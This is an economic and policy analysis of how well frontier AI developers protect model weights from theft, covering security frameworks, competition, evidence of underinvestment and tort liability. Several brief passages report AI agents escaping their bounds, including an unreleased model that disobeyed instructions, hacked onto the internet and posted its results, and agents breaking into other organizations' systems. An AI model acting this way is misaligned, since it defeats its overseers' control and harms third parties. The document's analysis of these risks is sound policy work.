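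Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) makes the same argument and applies it to specific security levels. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Google recommends RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development. For models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, it recommends SL4, but says the whole frontier field must adopt that level.

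Google can continue without reaching the recommended security level if it judges its security adequate by other means, such as matching or exceeding what other developers apply to similar models. It may also lower a recommendation if a model can't do anything meaningfully different from publicly available models with weaker security. Both provisions make sense for a company that can't control its rivals' defenses. But if every developer judged its security by comparison with the others, any shared level would pass, including a very low one. Google says its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels.

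The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the industry, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4 at two thresholds. The first is when a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The second is when models can do the work of all Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

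The required level of security also depends on who takes part in a credible safety regime. Anthropic wants security strong enough to stop the most capable plausible attackers outside that regime. Developers inside it would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights, so wider participation could make adequate security cheaper for everyone.

When Anthropic (2026) introduced the split in February, it said that it had been able to adopt its current protections, called ASL-3, alone and at reasonable cost, but that stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. To illustrate the difficulty, it quoted a statement about SL5 that RAND made in 2024 and has since qualified. That statement is weak support for withholding a promise to reach SL4, which is less demanding than SL5.

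An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving its competitors. In the appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that has passed the threshold for automated research.

| What Anthropic has strong or clear evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is about to have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
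| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A developer with a large lead loses little by waiting, and one whose rivals are all careful can wait without falling behind. The first two commitments therefore cover situations in which putting security first does relatively little harm to a developer's competitive position. Neither applies when Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, the situation in which a developer in the game does badly by acting alone. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but doesn't promise to.

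Promising to match careful competitors makes sense when each developer wants to act if the others do. But Anthropic's promise applies only when it has strong evidence about its competitors' defenses, and it admits that it will often lack this information. The evidence is hard to get when competitors keep their defenses secret to guard against thieves.

### Are these conditions an excuse?

A developer that wanted to delay expensive security could justify the delay by pointing to a competitor that hadn't bought it, and the competitor could do the same. Such a developer's policy might look the same as that of one actually caught in a collective action problem.

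Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, that the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy weakens its commitments on future security. The old policy started from strong protections and let Anthropic relax them if competitors did not have similar ones. Under the new one, Anthropic starts from weaker protections and adopts stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the weaker protections then stay in place.

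Williams and Freund worry that other companies, many of which modeled their policies on Anthropic's, could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without also publishing the detailed risk reports and safety goals that Anthropic added. They accept that the collective action problem is real, and note that Anthropic didn't lower any protection it already had. They came to see the change more positively as they studied it, because they prefer an honest account of a company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep.

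Williams and Freund also suggest a way to test whether a company believes its own argument. A developer caught in a collective action problem should want rules that bind everyone, and they thought Anthropic was doing less to get such rules than its argument implied it should. Even strong lobbying wouldn't settle the question, because a developer may want a rule that stops rivals from undercutting it without wanting one strict enough to protect the public.

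Anthropic has one rule that makes it harder to use competitors as an excuse. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks, its board and an independent trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the report that makes this argument. The report must also compare Anthropic's protections with those of relevant competitors. Nobody outside the company can veto the decision, except the trust, to the extent that it is independent.

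### Can competition raise security spending?

The two-developer game assumes that security drives customers away, but it could attract them. A bank that sends confidential documents to an AI company has good reason to ask how well the company protects its systems. Suppose the only developer to secure its weights gains 1 in market position instead of losing 3. Its payoff is then 3, and its rival's is −1. Each developer will then secure its weights whatever the other does.

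Businesses are better placed than most consumers to reward security, because they often have specialists who question suppliers about it. However, they mainly want to protect their own data. Many measures that protect customer data, such as tight control over staff access, also protect the weights. But a customer has much less reason to pay for an isolated network that keeps a foreign government from copying the model, especially if the network slows the service.

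Even customers who understand security don't always lead companies to provide more of it. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2021) studies two companies whose customers are harmed when hackers break in. Companies with more customers attract more hackers. Some customers consider this risk when choosing a company, and the rest ignore it.

If the companies charge for their products, they always invest too little in security. Growth attracts hackers, so customers who notice the risk are reluctant to join a growing company, and a company gains less by cutting its price. Better security reduces this reluctance, so the companies compete harder on price and earn less. They therefore hold back on security, especially when more customers pay attention to security.

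For example, if the hackers' gain per customer and a company's own damage from a breach are both 1, and each customer's loss and the cost factor for security are both 2, it would be best for society if the companies repaired 50 percent of their vulnerabilities. They repair 25 percent if no customers consider security, and only 14 percent if all of them do. A monopolist that serves informed customers would choose the level that is best for itself and its customers combined, because customers would pay more for a safer product.

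Competition can raise security investment when companies make their money from advertising. They charge users nothing, so rivals can't undercut them on price, and each informed customer they attract adds advertising revenue. They may even spend more on security than is best for society. This has little relevance to Anthropic, which has no advertising business. It may be more relevant to a developer that offers free AI funded by advertising, though its users are probably less likely to ask about security.

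de Cornière and Taylor leave out thieves who switch between the two companies, on the grounds that hackers can choose from many companies in other markets. That is reasonable for customer data, but only a few companies have frontier weights. Their model also counts only the harm to the companies and their customers. The evidence they cite from real software markets is mixed: one study found that companies facing more competition released security repairs faster, while another found that they released them more slowly.

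*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a benefit from competition among companies that buy access to a developer's model. One developer sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use the model to run chatbots. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra training data to reduce harmful mistakes, such as unqualified legal advice. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take business from the others, so competition generally leads the agencies to invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit.

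The developer may still invest too little in making its model safer, because the agencies don't pay it the full value of the improvement. Together they would be willing to pay more for a safer model, but each negotiates its fee separately. Frontier developers correspond to the developer in this setup rather than to the agencies. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and studies a model's mistakes rather than theft of its weights. An agency is harmed by its own chatbot's mistakes, but it may never notice the theft of the underlying model.

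There is some evidence that developers don't always wait for their rivals before improving security, such as Anthropic's decision to delay training while it improved its protection against theft. Anthropic also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one in 2023. Copying a policy document costs far less than copying a security program, but the similar policies show that companies sometimes follow each other towards greater caution.

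In the weights example, a shift of just over 1 percent of customers would determine whether competition raises or lowers security spending. One percent of customers is worth $150 million in profit over half a year. The developer gains $160 million by raising its extra security spending from nothing to $40 million, so it would not do this if the resulting delay drove away 1.1 percent of its customers for half a year. Raising spending from $40 million to the $240 million that would be best for society loses the developer $160 million, but it would still do so if the better security attracted 1.1 percent more customers for the same period. If its rival then did the same, neither would gain customers, but each would have to keep spending to avoid losing them.

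## Do developers in fact spend too little?

Nobody can directly observe the gap between what a developer spends on security and what would be best for society, because the second amount has to be calculated from inputs that are mostly guesses. Outsiders therefore have to look for indirect signs. A developer might devote little money or staff to security, fall short of the level experts recommend, loosen its own requirements as a deadline approaches, or spend more only after something goes wrong. Each of these would be some evidence of underinvestment, but a developer that spends the right amount could also do any of them.

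### Spending and staff

Much of the public information about staffing concerns Anthropic. In 2022 its security team was two part-time people, including Ladish. By February 2024, he says in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the team had grown to a few dozen and was due to double soon. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it expected its ASL-3 security standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees" to work on security and related tasks. (ASL-3 is one of Anthropic's own AI safety levels, which are separate from RAND's scale.) That figure is an estimate of what the standard requires rather than a headcount, and "related tasks" could cover many kinds of work.

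Anthropic has since added to this effort. Williams and Freund mention its goal of launching "moonshot" research projects to reach unprecedented levels of security. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that these projects were under way but did not give a budget. In August 2026 it reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

The Gordon–Loeb model gives a way to interpret such a number. If a developer chooses its budget purely in its own interest, its spending implies how much it expects to lose from a theft. Solving the first-order condition from the weights example for the loss gives:

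L = (αz + 1)² / (αv)

Suppose each engineer costs $1 million a year and all 150 work on protecting the weights, so that z is $150 million. With v at 50 percent, the implied private loss depends heavily on α, the effectiveness of each dollar:

| α per million dollars | Private loss that would justify $150 million |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | $1.25 billion |
| 0.1 | $5.1 billion |
| 1 | $45.6 billion |

In the original example, α is 0.1 and the developer would lose $0.5 billion. On those assumptions, a developer that spent $150 million would either expect to lose ten times as much or also care about other people's losses. But if only a third of the engineers worked on the weights, the implied loss would fall to about $0.7 billion, close to the figure in the example. The staff transfer therefore doesn't show whether the company takes outsiders' losses into account.

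The timing is hard to interpret too. Anthropic moved the engineers shortly after it and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Anthropic may spend more only after an incident, or it may have learned of new weaknesses from the incidents and sensibly spent more to fix them. Its earlier budget was too low only if it could have known about the weaknesses beforehand. The incidents also involved escaping agents rather than thieves, although some defenses, such as isolated networks and limits on outgoing data, work against both.

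### The security level developers have reached

Ladish guessed in early 2024 that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. He thought they could stop most opportunistic attackers, but not a well-resourced criminal group, and certainly not a state that made them a priority. In July 2026, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* described AI companies' cybersecurity as "lacking, to put it mildly". Neither judgment comes from a test. Ladish had left Anthropic two years before his guess, and Transformer made its remark in passing, without giving evidence.

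Anthropic has since claimed a higher level. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it announced that it was putting the ASL-3 standard into effect with the release of Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to make the weights highly secure against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes both state programs that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with state-like resources. This is closer to RAND's SL3 than to its SL4.

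Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company met the standard. The policy called for independent checks and test attacks by outside experts, but the findings went to management. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the company's own account of whether it met the standard, as they do with any developer that doesn't publish its audits.

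Falling short of SL3 could matter a great deal, because effective attacks can require few resources. Ladish describes how the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022 by tricking people, without using any secret software flaws. The group took source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. It also stole source code from Microsoft. Both companies could afford excellent security, so they may have spent too little, or they may have spent plenty and been breached because somebody made a mistake.

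A developer below the recommended level may also be right to stay there. RAND's levels describe what it would take to stop a given attacker, but they don't compare the cost with the harm prevented. The earlier examples included cases where spending nothing more was best even for society.

### The May 2025 change to ASL-3

Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, Anthropic made what it called "a minor revision" to its ASL-3 standard, narrowing the set of attackers it had to stop. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded any insider who had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access, whether or not they worked for a state.

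It is difficult to tell how minor it was. Anthropic referred to a "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model, but gave no figure. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so if an employee could steal the weights, a criminal with that employee's login might be able to as well. But Anthropic had published plans in October 2024 to require a second person's approval, a hardware key and a written reason before anyone got temporary access to the weights, which would make a stolen login much less useful. Anthropic also said it would keep strengthening its protection against insiders as it prepared for higher levels.

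Anthropic gave two reasons for the change, one for each of the dangers that bring a model under the standard. The first danger is that a model could help people with only basic scientific training build biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic argued that this would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any subject) than through theft. But a single employee who posted the weights online would also give everyone an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not undo that the way it can fix a jailbreak.

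The second danger is a model that can do all the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic expected the main risk to be that the model would sabotage the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal it. This overlooks what a less careful rival could do with a stolen copy of an automated researcher. The standard also had to protect every model up to the next threshold, at which AI would dramatically speed up its own development, so some of the models it covered could be much more valuable to a thief than the first one.

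Both reasons concern harm to outsiders rather than the company's own losses. If Anthropic was right that insiders added little to that harm, stricter protection would have been worth little to society, and relaxing the standard did not widen the spending gap.

The deadline gave Anthropic a less respectable motive for changing the standard. Under its policy, if it could not meet the standard, it had to use a temporary substitute, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, and delete the weights if that failed. It also had to pause training of any comparable or more capable model until it met the standard. A company about to release its best model would very much want to avoid these measures. But if Anthropic already met the old standard on May 13, the deadline had nothing to do with the change. An audit from before that date would probably show whether it did.

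### Does the lack of known thefts mean that security is adequate?

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no confirmed thefts of model weights on the public record up to December 2025. Later events have not clearly changed this. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the closest recent case. Criminals broke into Fireworks, which provides AI systems to more than 10,000 customers, twice in October 2026, the second time through a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. They took billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". That last category could include weights, but Fireworks is not a frontier developer.

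In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models. One of its five main findings is that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. None of the five mentions stolen weights, but the report also has a classified annex.

People have stolen AI secrets other than model weights. According to *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a jury convicted a former Google employee earlier that year of stealing proprietary information about the company's AI development.

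The absence of known weight thefts would be good evidence of strong security if thefts always became public. Suppose five developers each face a 10 percent yearly chance of theft with weak security and a 2 percent chance with strong security, as in the weights example. The chance of no thefts over two years is 35 percent if security is weak and 82 percent if it is strong. After two years without a theft, someone who initially thought weak and strong security equally likely should consider strong security about 70 percent likely.

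But suppose only one theft in four becomes public. The chance of hearing about no thefts is then 78 percent with weak security and 95 percent with strong security, and the same person should end up only 55 percent confident that security is strong. Companies with weak security may also be worse at noticing thefts. If they notice and disclose one theft in ten, and companies with strong security notice and disclose half, both have a 1 percent yearly chance of a publicly known theft, so the lack of known thefts is no evidence of strong security.

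Many thefts may stay hidden. Ladish points out that leaked records revealed targets that America's National Security Agency had attacked, most of which had never appeared in public reports of break-ins. Companies can also be slow to report the incidents they notice. Transformer reports that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that an unreleased model had disobeyed instructions, hacked its way onto the internet and posted its test results there.

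This doesn't mean that hidden thefts have happened. A state might have tried to steal weights and failed, decided that distillation was cheaper, or not thought the weights worth the effort until recently.

### What Congress has asked the developers

Members of Congress have asked for some of the missing information. On April 29, 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They asked whether each company believed it could robustly protect its weights from Chinese attackers, what it would need if it couldn't, and how many people had privileged access to the weights. They requested answers by May 26. In August, Banks asked how difficult it would be for China to steal the most powerful models that companies had not yet disclosed (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

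On September 30, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for details of their defenses. Khanna warned that China could erase America's lead in AI by stealing the weights of an advanced model. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

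No replies to the senators or to Khanna seem to be public. The most useful answer would probably be the number of people with access to the weights, because outsiders could compare it with the low tens that some of RAND's experts recommended and track it from year to year. The number of attempted thefts would be harder to interpret, because a company that reports none may have had none or may have failed to detect them.

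### The skeptics' case

Some similar claims about other industries turned out to be wrong. In *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, a working paper from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, Dourado (2012) argues that people who want regulation too often find an externality and assume that the market has failed. He defines a market failure as a trade that doesn't happen even though it would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. An externality can exist without such a failure.

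His best-known example is beekeeping, which the economist James Meade described in 1952 as a case of market failure because beekeepers and apple growers each benefit from the other without paying. Two decades later, Steven Cheung talked to some beekeepers and growers and found that growers routinely paid beekeepers to bring their hives. In other cases, people rely on informal pressure. Dourado cites interviews in which security staff at internet providers said they contact each other to stop attacks and expect the same help in return.

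Neither solution works well for model weights. In the weights example, raising the developer's extra spending from $40 million to $240 million costs the developer a net $160 million and saves everyone else $960 million, so both sides would gain if everyone else paid the developer $200 million to do it. Dourado describes this kind of trade, but here the possible victims are most of the world's population, who can't negotiate as apple growers can. Only a government could plausibly pay on their behalf.

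Informal pressure among developers is more promising, since there are only a few at the frontier. But they can't detect or punish a rival's weak security as easily as internet providers, which can see attacks coming from another provider's network and block them.

Dourado also argues that the cheapest solution may be for the victims to protect themselves. During the 2008 war with Russia, a Georgian newspaper whose website was under attack moved it to Google's servers. Hospitals could repair their own software, and they have good reason to anyway, because open-weight models will soon give attackers similar abilities. Such repairs would reduce the benefit of guarding the weights. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because protecting everyone is likely to cost far more than protecting a file.

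His most important point is that an externality may no longer matter at the level people have already chosen. If education benefits society mainly because people learn to read, and everyone learns to read before they can leave school, then subsidizing the last year of school doesn't add to this benefit. Similarly, a developer might buy so much security to protect itself that further spending would do little for anyone else. This is roughly true in the weights example when the developer's own loss is $15 billion, since the remaining gap then costs society only $32 million a year.

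This is less likely to be true of protection against states. Dourado notes in a footnote that such an externality can still cause a market failure when people can't buy the good in small amounts. The all-or-nothing $1 billion program in the earlier example is such a good.

Dourado argues that companies already take security seriously, citing surveys in which executives call it a priority and report rising budgets. He acknowledges that the surveys don't show the budgets are large enough. He also cites a 2000 estimate by Kevin Soo Hoo that companies earned a lower return on the last dollar they spent on security than on other technology, which would mean they were overinvesting. But if Soo Hoo counted only the companies' own savings, the estimate doesn't show whether they spent enough to protect anyone else.

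Dourado complains that people who worry about underinvestment rarely name the precautions that companies are neglecting. But for model weights, RAND now lists 262 controls for SL3 alone, and the SL5 Task Force describes the technology that is still missing. Neither has shown that a particular developer lacks a control whose benefits exceed its costs. Dourado thinks people who want the government to intervene should have to prove this. That is a reasonable rule for ordinary business software, but for model weights, most of the evidence is available only to the developers. If they keep it secret, the lack of proof is only weak evidence that the market works.

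### What else could explain weak security?

If an audit found that a developer's weights were poorly protected, the cause might be the externality, competition, a shortage of specialists, technical limits or ignorance of the threat. These explanations lead to different predictions about what would improve security.

| Cause | What should improve security |
|---|---|
| Externality | Charging the developer for other people's losses, or paying for its security |
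| Competition | Making every rival adopt the same measures |
| Shortage of specialists | Training more of them (extra money would mostly raise their pay) |
| Technical limits | Research into new defenses |
| Ignorance | A convincing warning, even if costs and rewards stay the same |

Dourado thinks that if private owners of critical infrastructure underinvest in security, the likely cause is ignorance, or regulation in the case of regulated utilities. Ignorance doesn't fit Anthropic very well. The company names the attackers that ASL-3 does not cover, and its plans from October 2024 included planting fake model weights to catch intruders. It may still underestimate how likely an attack is. If developers quickly improved their security after a secret briefing from an intelligence agency, while similar developers that weren't briefed did not, that would be good evidence of ignorance.

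A shortage of specialists was plausible in 2022, when Ladish was trying to find more people to work on AI security. Anthropic's security team then grew from two part-timers to a few dozen people in two years, so any shortage was not absolute. Anthropic also moved product engineers into security work, perhaps because it couldn't hire enough specialists, or perhaps only because it was in a hurry. Job vacancies that stay open despite rising pay would be clearer evidence of a shortage.

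Technical limits can't explain a failure to reach SL3, since RAND thinks a developer could do this within a year and Anthropic reports that its own ASL-3 standard "did prove feasible". Technical limits are a much better explanation for weak protection against states. The American government has more reason than a company to prevent espionage because it bears far more of the harm, yet Chinese hackers stole 22 million of its personnel records, including the detailed background checks of people with security clearances. A developer's failure against the same attackers therefore doesn't prove that its incentives are wrong.

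The externality and competition are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both predict that a developer will choose too little security even when it understands the threat and can do something about it. The developer's choice of security measures could help distinguish them. Guards and outside testing cost money but hardly slow research, while limiting access to the weights costs little but can take up a lot of researchers' time. A developer worried mainly about its rivals would pay for guards and testing but avoid limiting access. A developer that ignores outsiders' losses would adopt both kinds of measures where they protect its own business, but neither to stop a spy agency that would never take its customers.

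Anthropic's decision to delay training suggests that competition does not always determine what a developer does, although the company also says it can't commit to the strongest protections on its own. A developer's records of the measures it considered and rejected would be better evidence than that decision or statement, especially if they included the reasons and showed whether the company had considered losses to others.

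## Could liability make developers pay for the harm?

A lawsuit after a theft could reveal such records, because the victims' lawyers could demand the developer's internal documents. But the main economic reason to allow these lawsuits is that damages make the developer bear losses that would otherwise fall on others. In the weights example, a theft costs the developer $0.5 billion and everyone else $12 billion on average. If the developer always had to pay the $12 billion too, the best amount for it to spend on security would rise from $40 million to $240 million, which is also the best amount for society. Nobody would have to tell it which controls to buy, because it knows its systems better than any official does and would have a strong incentive to find the cheapest measures that work.

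### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbor's dynamite and pet tiger. American courts apply this rule mainly to abnormally dangerous activities. The usual rule for accidents is negligence, under which whoever caused the harm pays only if they failed to take reasonable care.

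*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) explains how strict liability and negligence can both, in theory, lead to the right amount of security. Under strict liability, a developer pays for its security and for all the harm, so it tries to minimize the same total as society does. Suppose instead that the rule is negligence and the courts decide that reasonable care means spending $240 million. A developer that spends this much owes no damages, and its expected cost is $250 million, including its own losses. If it spent less, it would also have to pay for everyone else's losses, and its expected cost would be at least $490 million, so it spends the $240 million.

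Strict liability is easier for a court to apply than negligence because the court only has to measure the harm. To decide negligence, it also has to determine how much security the developer had and how much it should have had. The amount it should have had depends on how the probability of a breach changes with security, which nobody knows.

Under a negligence rule, victims also bear the harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent, which is $240 million a year in the example, so the developer can ignore this harm when deciding whether to have the model at all. Suppose a specialized model would earn $300 million a year before security costs. The developer would keep it because its own cost is $250 million, even though the total cost to society is $490 million. Society would be better off without the model unless it was worth at least another $190 million to customers and others.

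Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that negligence law requires companies to take only well-established precautions, while strict liability gives them a reason to invent new ones. This matters for protecting model weights from states, since some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks negligence law can go further, because a court can find a company careless for carrying on an activity that it can't make safe. On that view, a developer that couldn't protect a very dangerous model might be negligent for training it.

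Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because AI benefits many people who don't pay for it. A developer that was strictly liable for misuse might withhold useful abilities because a few users could abuse them. This objection is weaker against strict liability for theft, because a developer can guard its weights more closely without withholding abilities from its customers. It still partly applies if the extra security delays the model's release.

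### What a victim would have to prove

Developers already have a legal duty to take reasonable care in storing their systems, according to Lawfare. Product liability, which is sometimes stricter, wouldn't cover a theft, because the developer never sold or distributed the stolen copy. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for strict liability under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would agree. They have generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous things such as guns, and an influential summary of American law excludes common activities. As more companies build models with dangerous abilities, it will get harder to call that work uncommon. For now, a victim would probably have to prove negligence.

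The developer's first defense would be that the thief caused the harm. Courts sometimes accept this, but often don't when the defendant let someone steal a dangerous object and the resulting harm was severe and easy to foresee. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 decision in which the Florida Supreme Court recognized a duty to guard anthrax against thieves who might use it to kill. Model weights are similar in that a thief might use them to kill, although he would also need chips and some skill.

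The victim would then have to show that the developer's security was unreasonably weak. The victim's lawyer could use RAND's list of 262 controls for SL3 to ask which were missing and why. The developer could reply that its competitors lacked the same controls.

Causation would probably be the hardest part of a claim to prove. The victim would need evidence that better security would have stopped the thief, that the attackers used the stolen model, and that they couldn't have done the same damage with a model they could download legally. A developer keeps records of what its customers ask, but it would have no record of how the stolen model was used on a thief's machines.

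Courts traditionally require each of these to be more likely than not, and this can weaken the incentive to spend. In the example, the chance of a theft is 2 percent if the developer takes reasonable care. If it spends only $40 million, the chance is 10 percent. Reasonable care would have prevented four in five of those thefts, so the victims could win. But if it spends $115 million, the chance is 4 percent, and reasonable care would have prevented only half the thefts. A court that applied the test literally would never find the developer liable at that level, so it would stop at $115 million.

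Courts have ways around this. Shavell describes proportional liability, under which a defendant who probably caused 40 percent of such harm pays 40 percent of the damages. Ramakrishnan points out that judges often require less proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless. In one well-known case, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. This would help a victim link weak security to the break-in, but it would not help show which model the attackers used.

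Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) lists who might sue after an AI agent broke into a company: the company, its workers, customers and shareholders. After a weight theft, the developer's own shareholders might have the easiest case, since they could point to a fall in the share price without knowing what the thief did. But their loss is part of the developer's private loss, so their lawsuit wouldn't make the developer pay for harm to outsiders.

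### Liability compared with regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Developers usually know more than regulators about how to protect their weights, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. A developer knows where its weights are, who uses them and which controls would slow its researchers down. Weil also argues that a jury is better informed than a regulator, because it judges the risk after seeing how the system failed. But intelligence agencies know more than developers do about state attackers. A developer that wrongly thinks no state wants its weights will spend too little on security, even if it would be liable for all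 the harm from a theft.

Developers may never be sued over stolen weights, which is a reason to prefer regulation to liability. A victim can't sue over a theft that nobody has noticed, and many thefts may stay secret. There may also be no one who can sue over losses to national security. If a foreign weapons laboratory uses stolen weights to design a better missile, the country it threatens is worse off, but no citizen has an injury to take to court.

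The threat of lawsuits could make thefts harder to discover. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages AI companies from investigating and disclosing risks, because their findings become evidence against them. A developer that installs better monitoring may find a theft it has to pay for, and an internal report on weak security may later convince a jury that the company knew about the problem. Strict liability wouldn't solve this, since a developer would still gain by not discovering thefts. A court could treat poor monitoring as negligent in itself, but only after somebody had discovered the theft some other way.

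It is less clear whether liability or regulation has lower administrative costs. Regulators must pay inspectors every year, whereas liability leads to legal costs only after an accident. But Shavell reports estimates that the liability system costs at least a dollar to run for every dollar that victims receive. There are also only a few frontier developers to inspect, so regulation might be cheap compared with the harm from a single theft.

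That leaves the question of whether the developer could pay.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment-proof if it can't fully pay the damages it owes. The threat of damages beyond what it can pay has no effect on it. A company with $10 million in assets loses the same amount whether it causes $10 million or $10 billion of harm.

Even the largest AI companies could be in this position. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) analyzes an example from the policy writer Dean Ball in which someone uses a model from Anthropic, then worth $800 billion, to do $5 trillion of damage. Baker assumes that the company would be bankrupt once it owed $400 billion, because much of its value would disappear in a crisis. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $500 million but the company's expected loss is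 only $40 million. The effect on spending is smaller than this twelvefold difference because, in Baker's model, each further dollar buys less safety. The company spends $13.3 million instead of $35.2 million.

The same limit applies in the weights example. Suppose the developer could pay at most $200 billion, even though its shares are worth far more before the disaster. The $1 trillion catastrophe then adds only 1 percent of $200 billion, or $2 billion, to its expected damages. The other $2 billion of harm is within its means. Suppose also that courts hold it liable after only one theft in five, perhaps because half of all thefts come to light and victims win 40 percent of those cases. Its average damages from a theft are:

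1/5 × (1% × $200 billion + $2 billion) = $0.8 billion

Adding this to the private loss of $0.5 billion and using the same formula gives the second row of the table. The other rows vary the chance that the developer is held liable and the limit on what it can pay. The last column is the total expected cost to society, excluding legal fees. Damages don't add to this total because they transfer money from the developer to those harmed.

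| Liability | Average damages from a theft | Security spending | Chance of theft | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $40 million | 10% | $1,290 million |
| One theft in five, up to $200 billion | $0.8 billion | $71 million | 6.2% | $846 million |
| One theft in five, in full | $2.4 billion | $110 million | 4.2% | $629 million |
| Every theft, up to $200 billion | $4 billion | $140 million | 3.3% | $557 million |
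| Every theft, in full | $12 billion | $240 million | 2.0% | $490 million |

The developer spends $240 million only if it must pay in full after every theft. Weak liability raises spending from $40 million to $71 million. That closes less than a sixth of the spending gap but removes more than half of the gap's cost to society, because the first extra dollars prevent the most harm. Legal fees wouldn't cancel this benefit. In the fourth row, the developer expects to pay $133 million a year in damages. Even if legal fees were just as high, they would be much less than the $733 million that this liability saves.

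The table tends to overstate the effect of liability, because it assumes that somebody could claim for every kind of harm. If a state steals the weights and uses them only for spying and weapons research, the developer may expect to pay no damages, which puts it back at $40 million. Liability could greatly improve protection against states if claims were possible. The all-or-nothing program in the earlier example costs $1 billion, and the developer buys it once a theft would cost it more than $1.25 billion. If damages averaged $4 billion in the cases it lost, the developer would buy the program as long as courts held it liable after at least 19 percent of thefts. For secret thefts by intelligence agencies, the actual percentage is probably far lower.

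The table may understate the effect of liability, because the owners of a bankrupt company can lose more than its victims collect. If a judgment for a catastrophe wiped out the developer's $1.5 trillion valuation, and one theft in five led to liability, the developer would spend about $130 million on protecting its weights instead of $71 million. The owners might lose as much without a lawsuit if the public blamed the company, in which case self-interest would already provide some of this incentive.

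The choice between negligence and strict liability matters more when the developer can't pay in full. The table assumes strict liability. If courts instead required $240 million of security and always held the developer liable when it spent less, its cheapest way to break the rule would be to spend $140 million. With the $200 billion limit, that would give it an expected cost of $290 million. Complying would cost it $250 million, so it would spend the full $240 million. Negligence works better here because the developer can avoid damages by being careful, while under strict liability it would have to pay however careful it was.

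This advantage disappears if victims rarely win. If the developer is held liable after one theft in five, breaking the rule costs it about $151 million, so it would spend $71 million on security rather than the $240 million the standard requires. Victims would have to win after at least 72 percent of thefts to make it comply. A court might do better by setting a lower standard, since the developer would comply with a $130 million standard even if victims won after only one theft in five.

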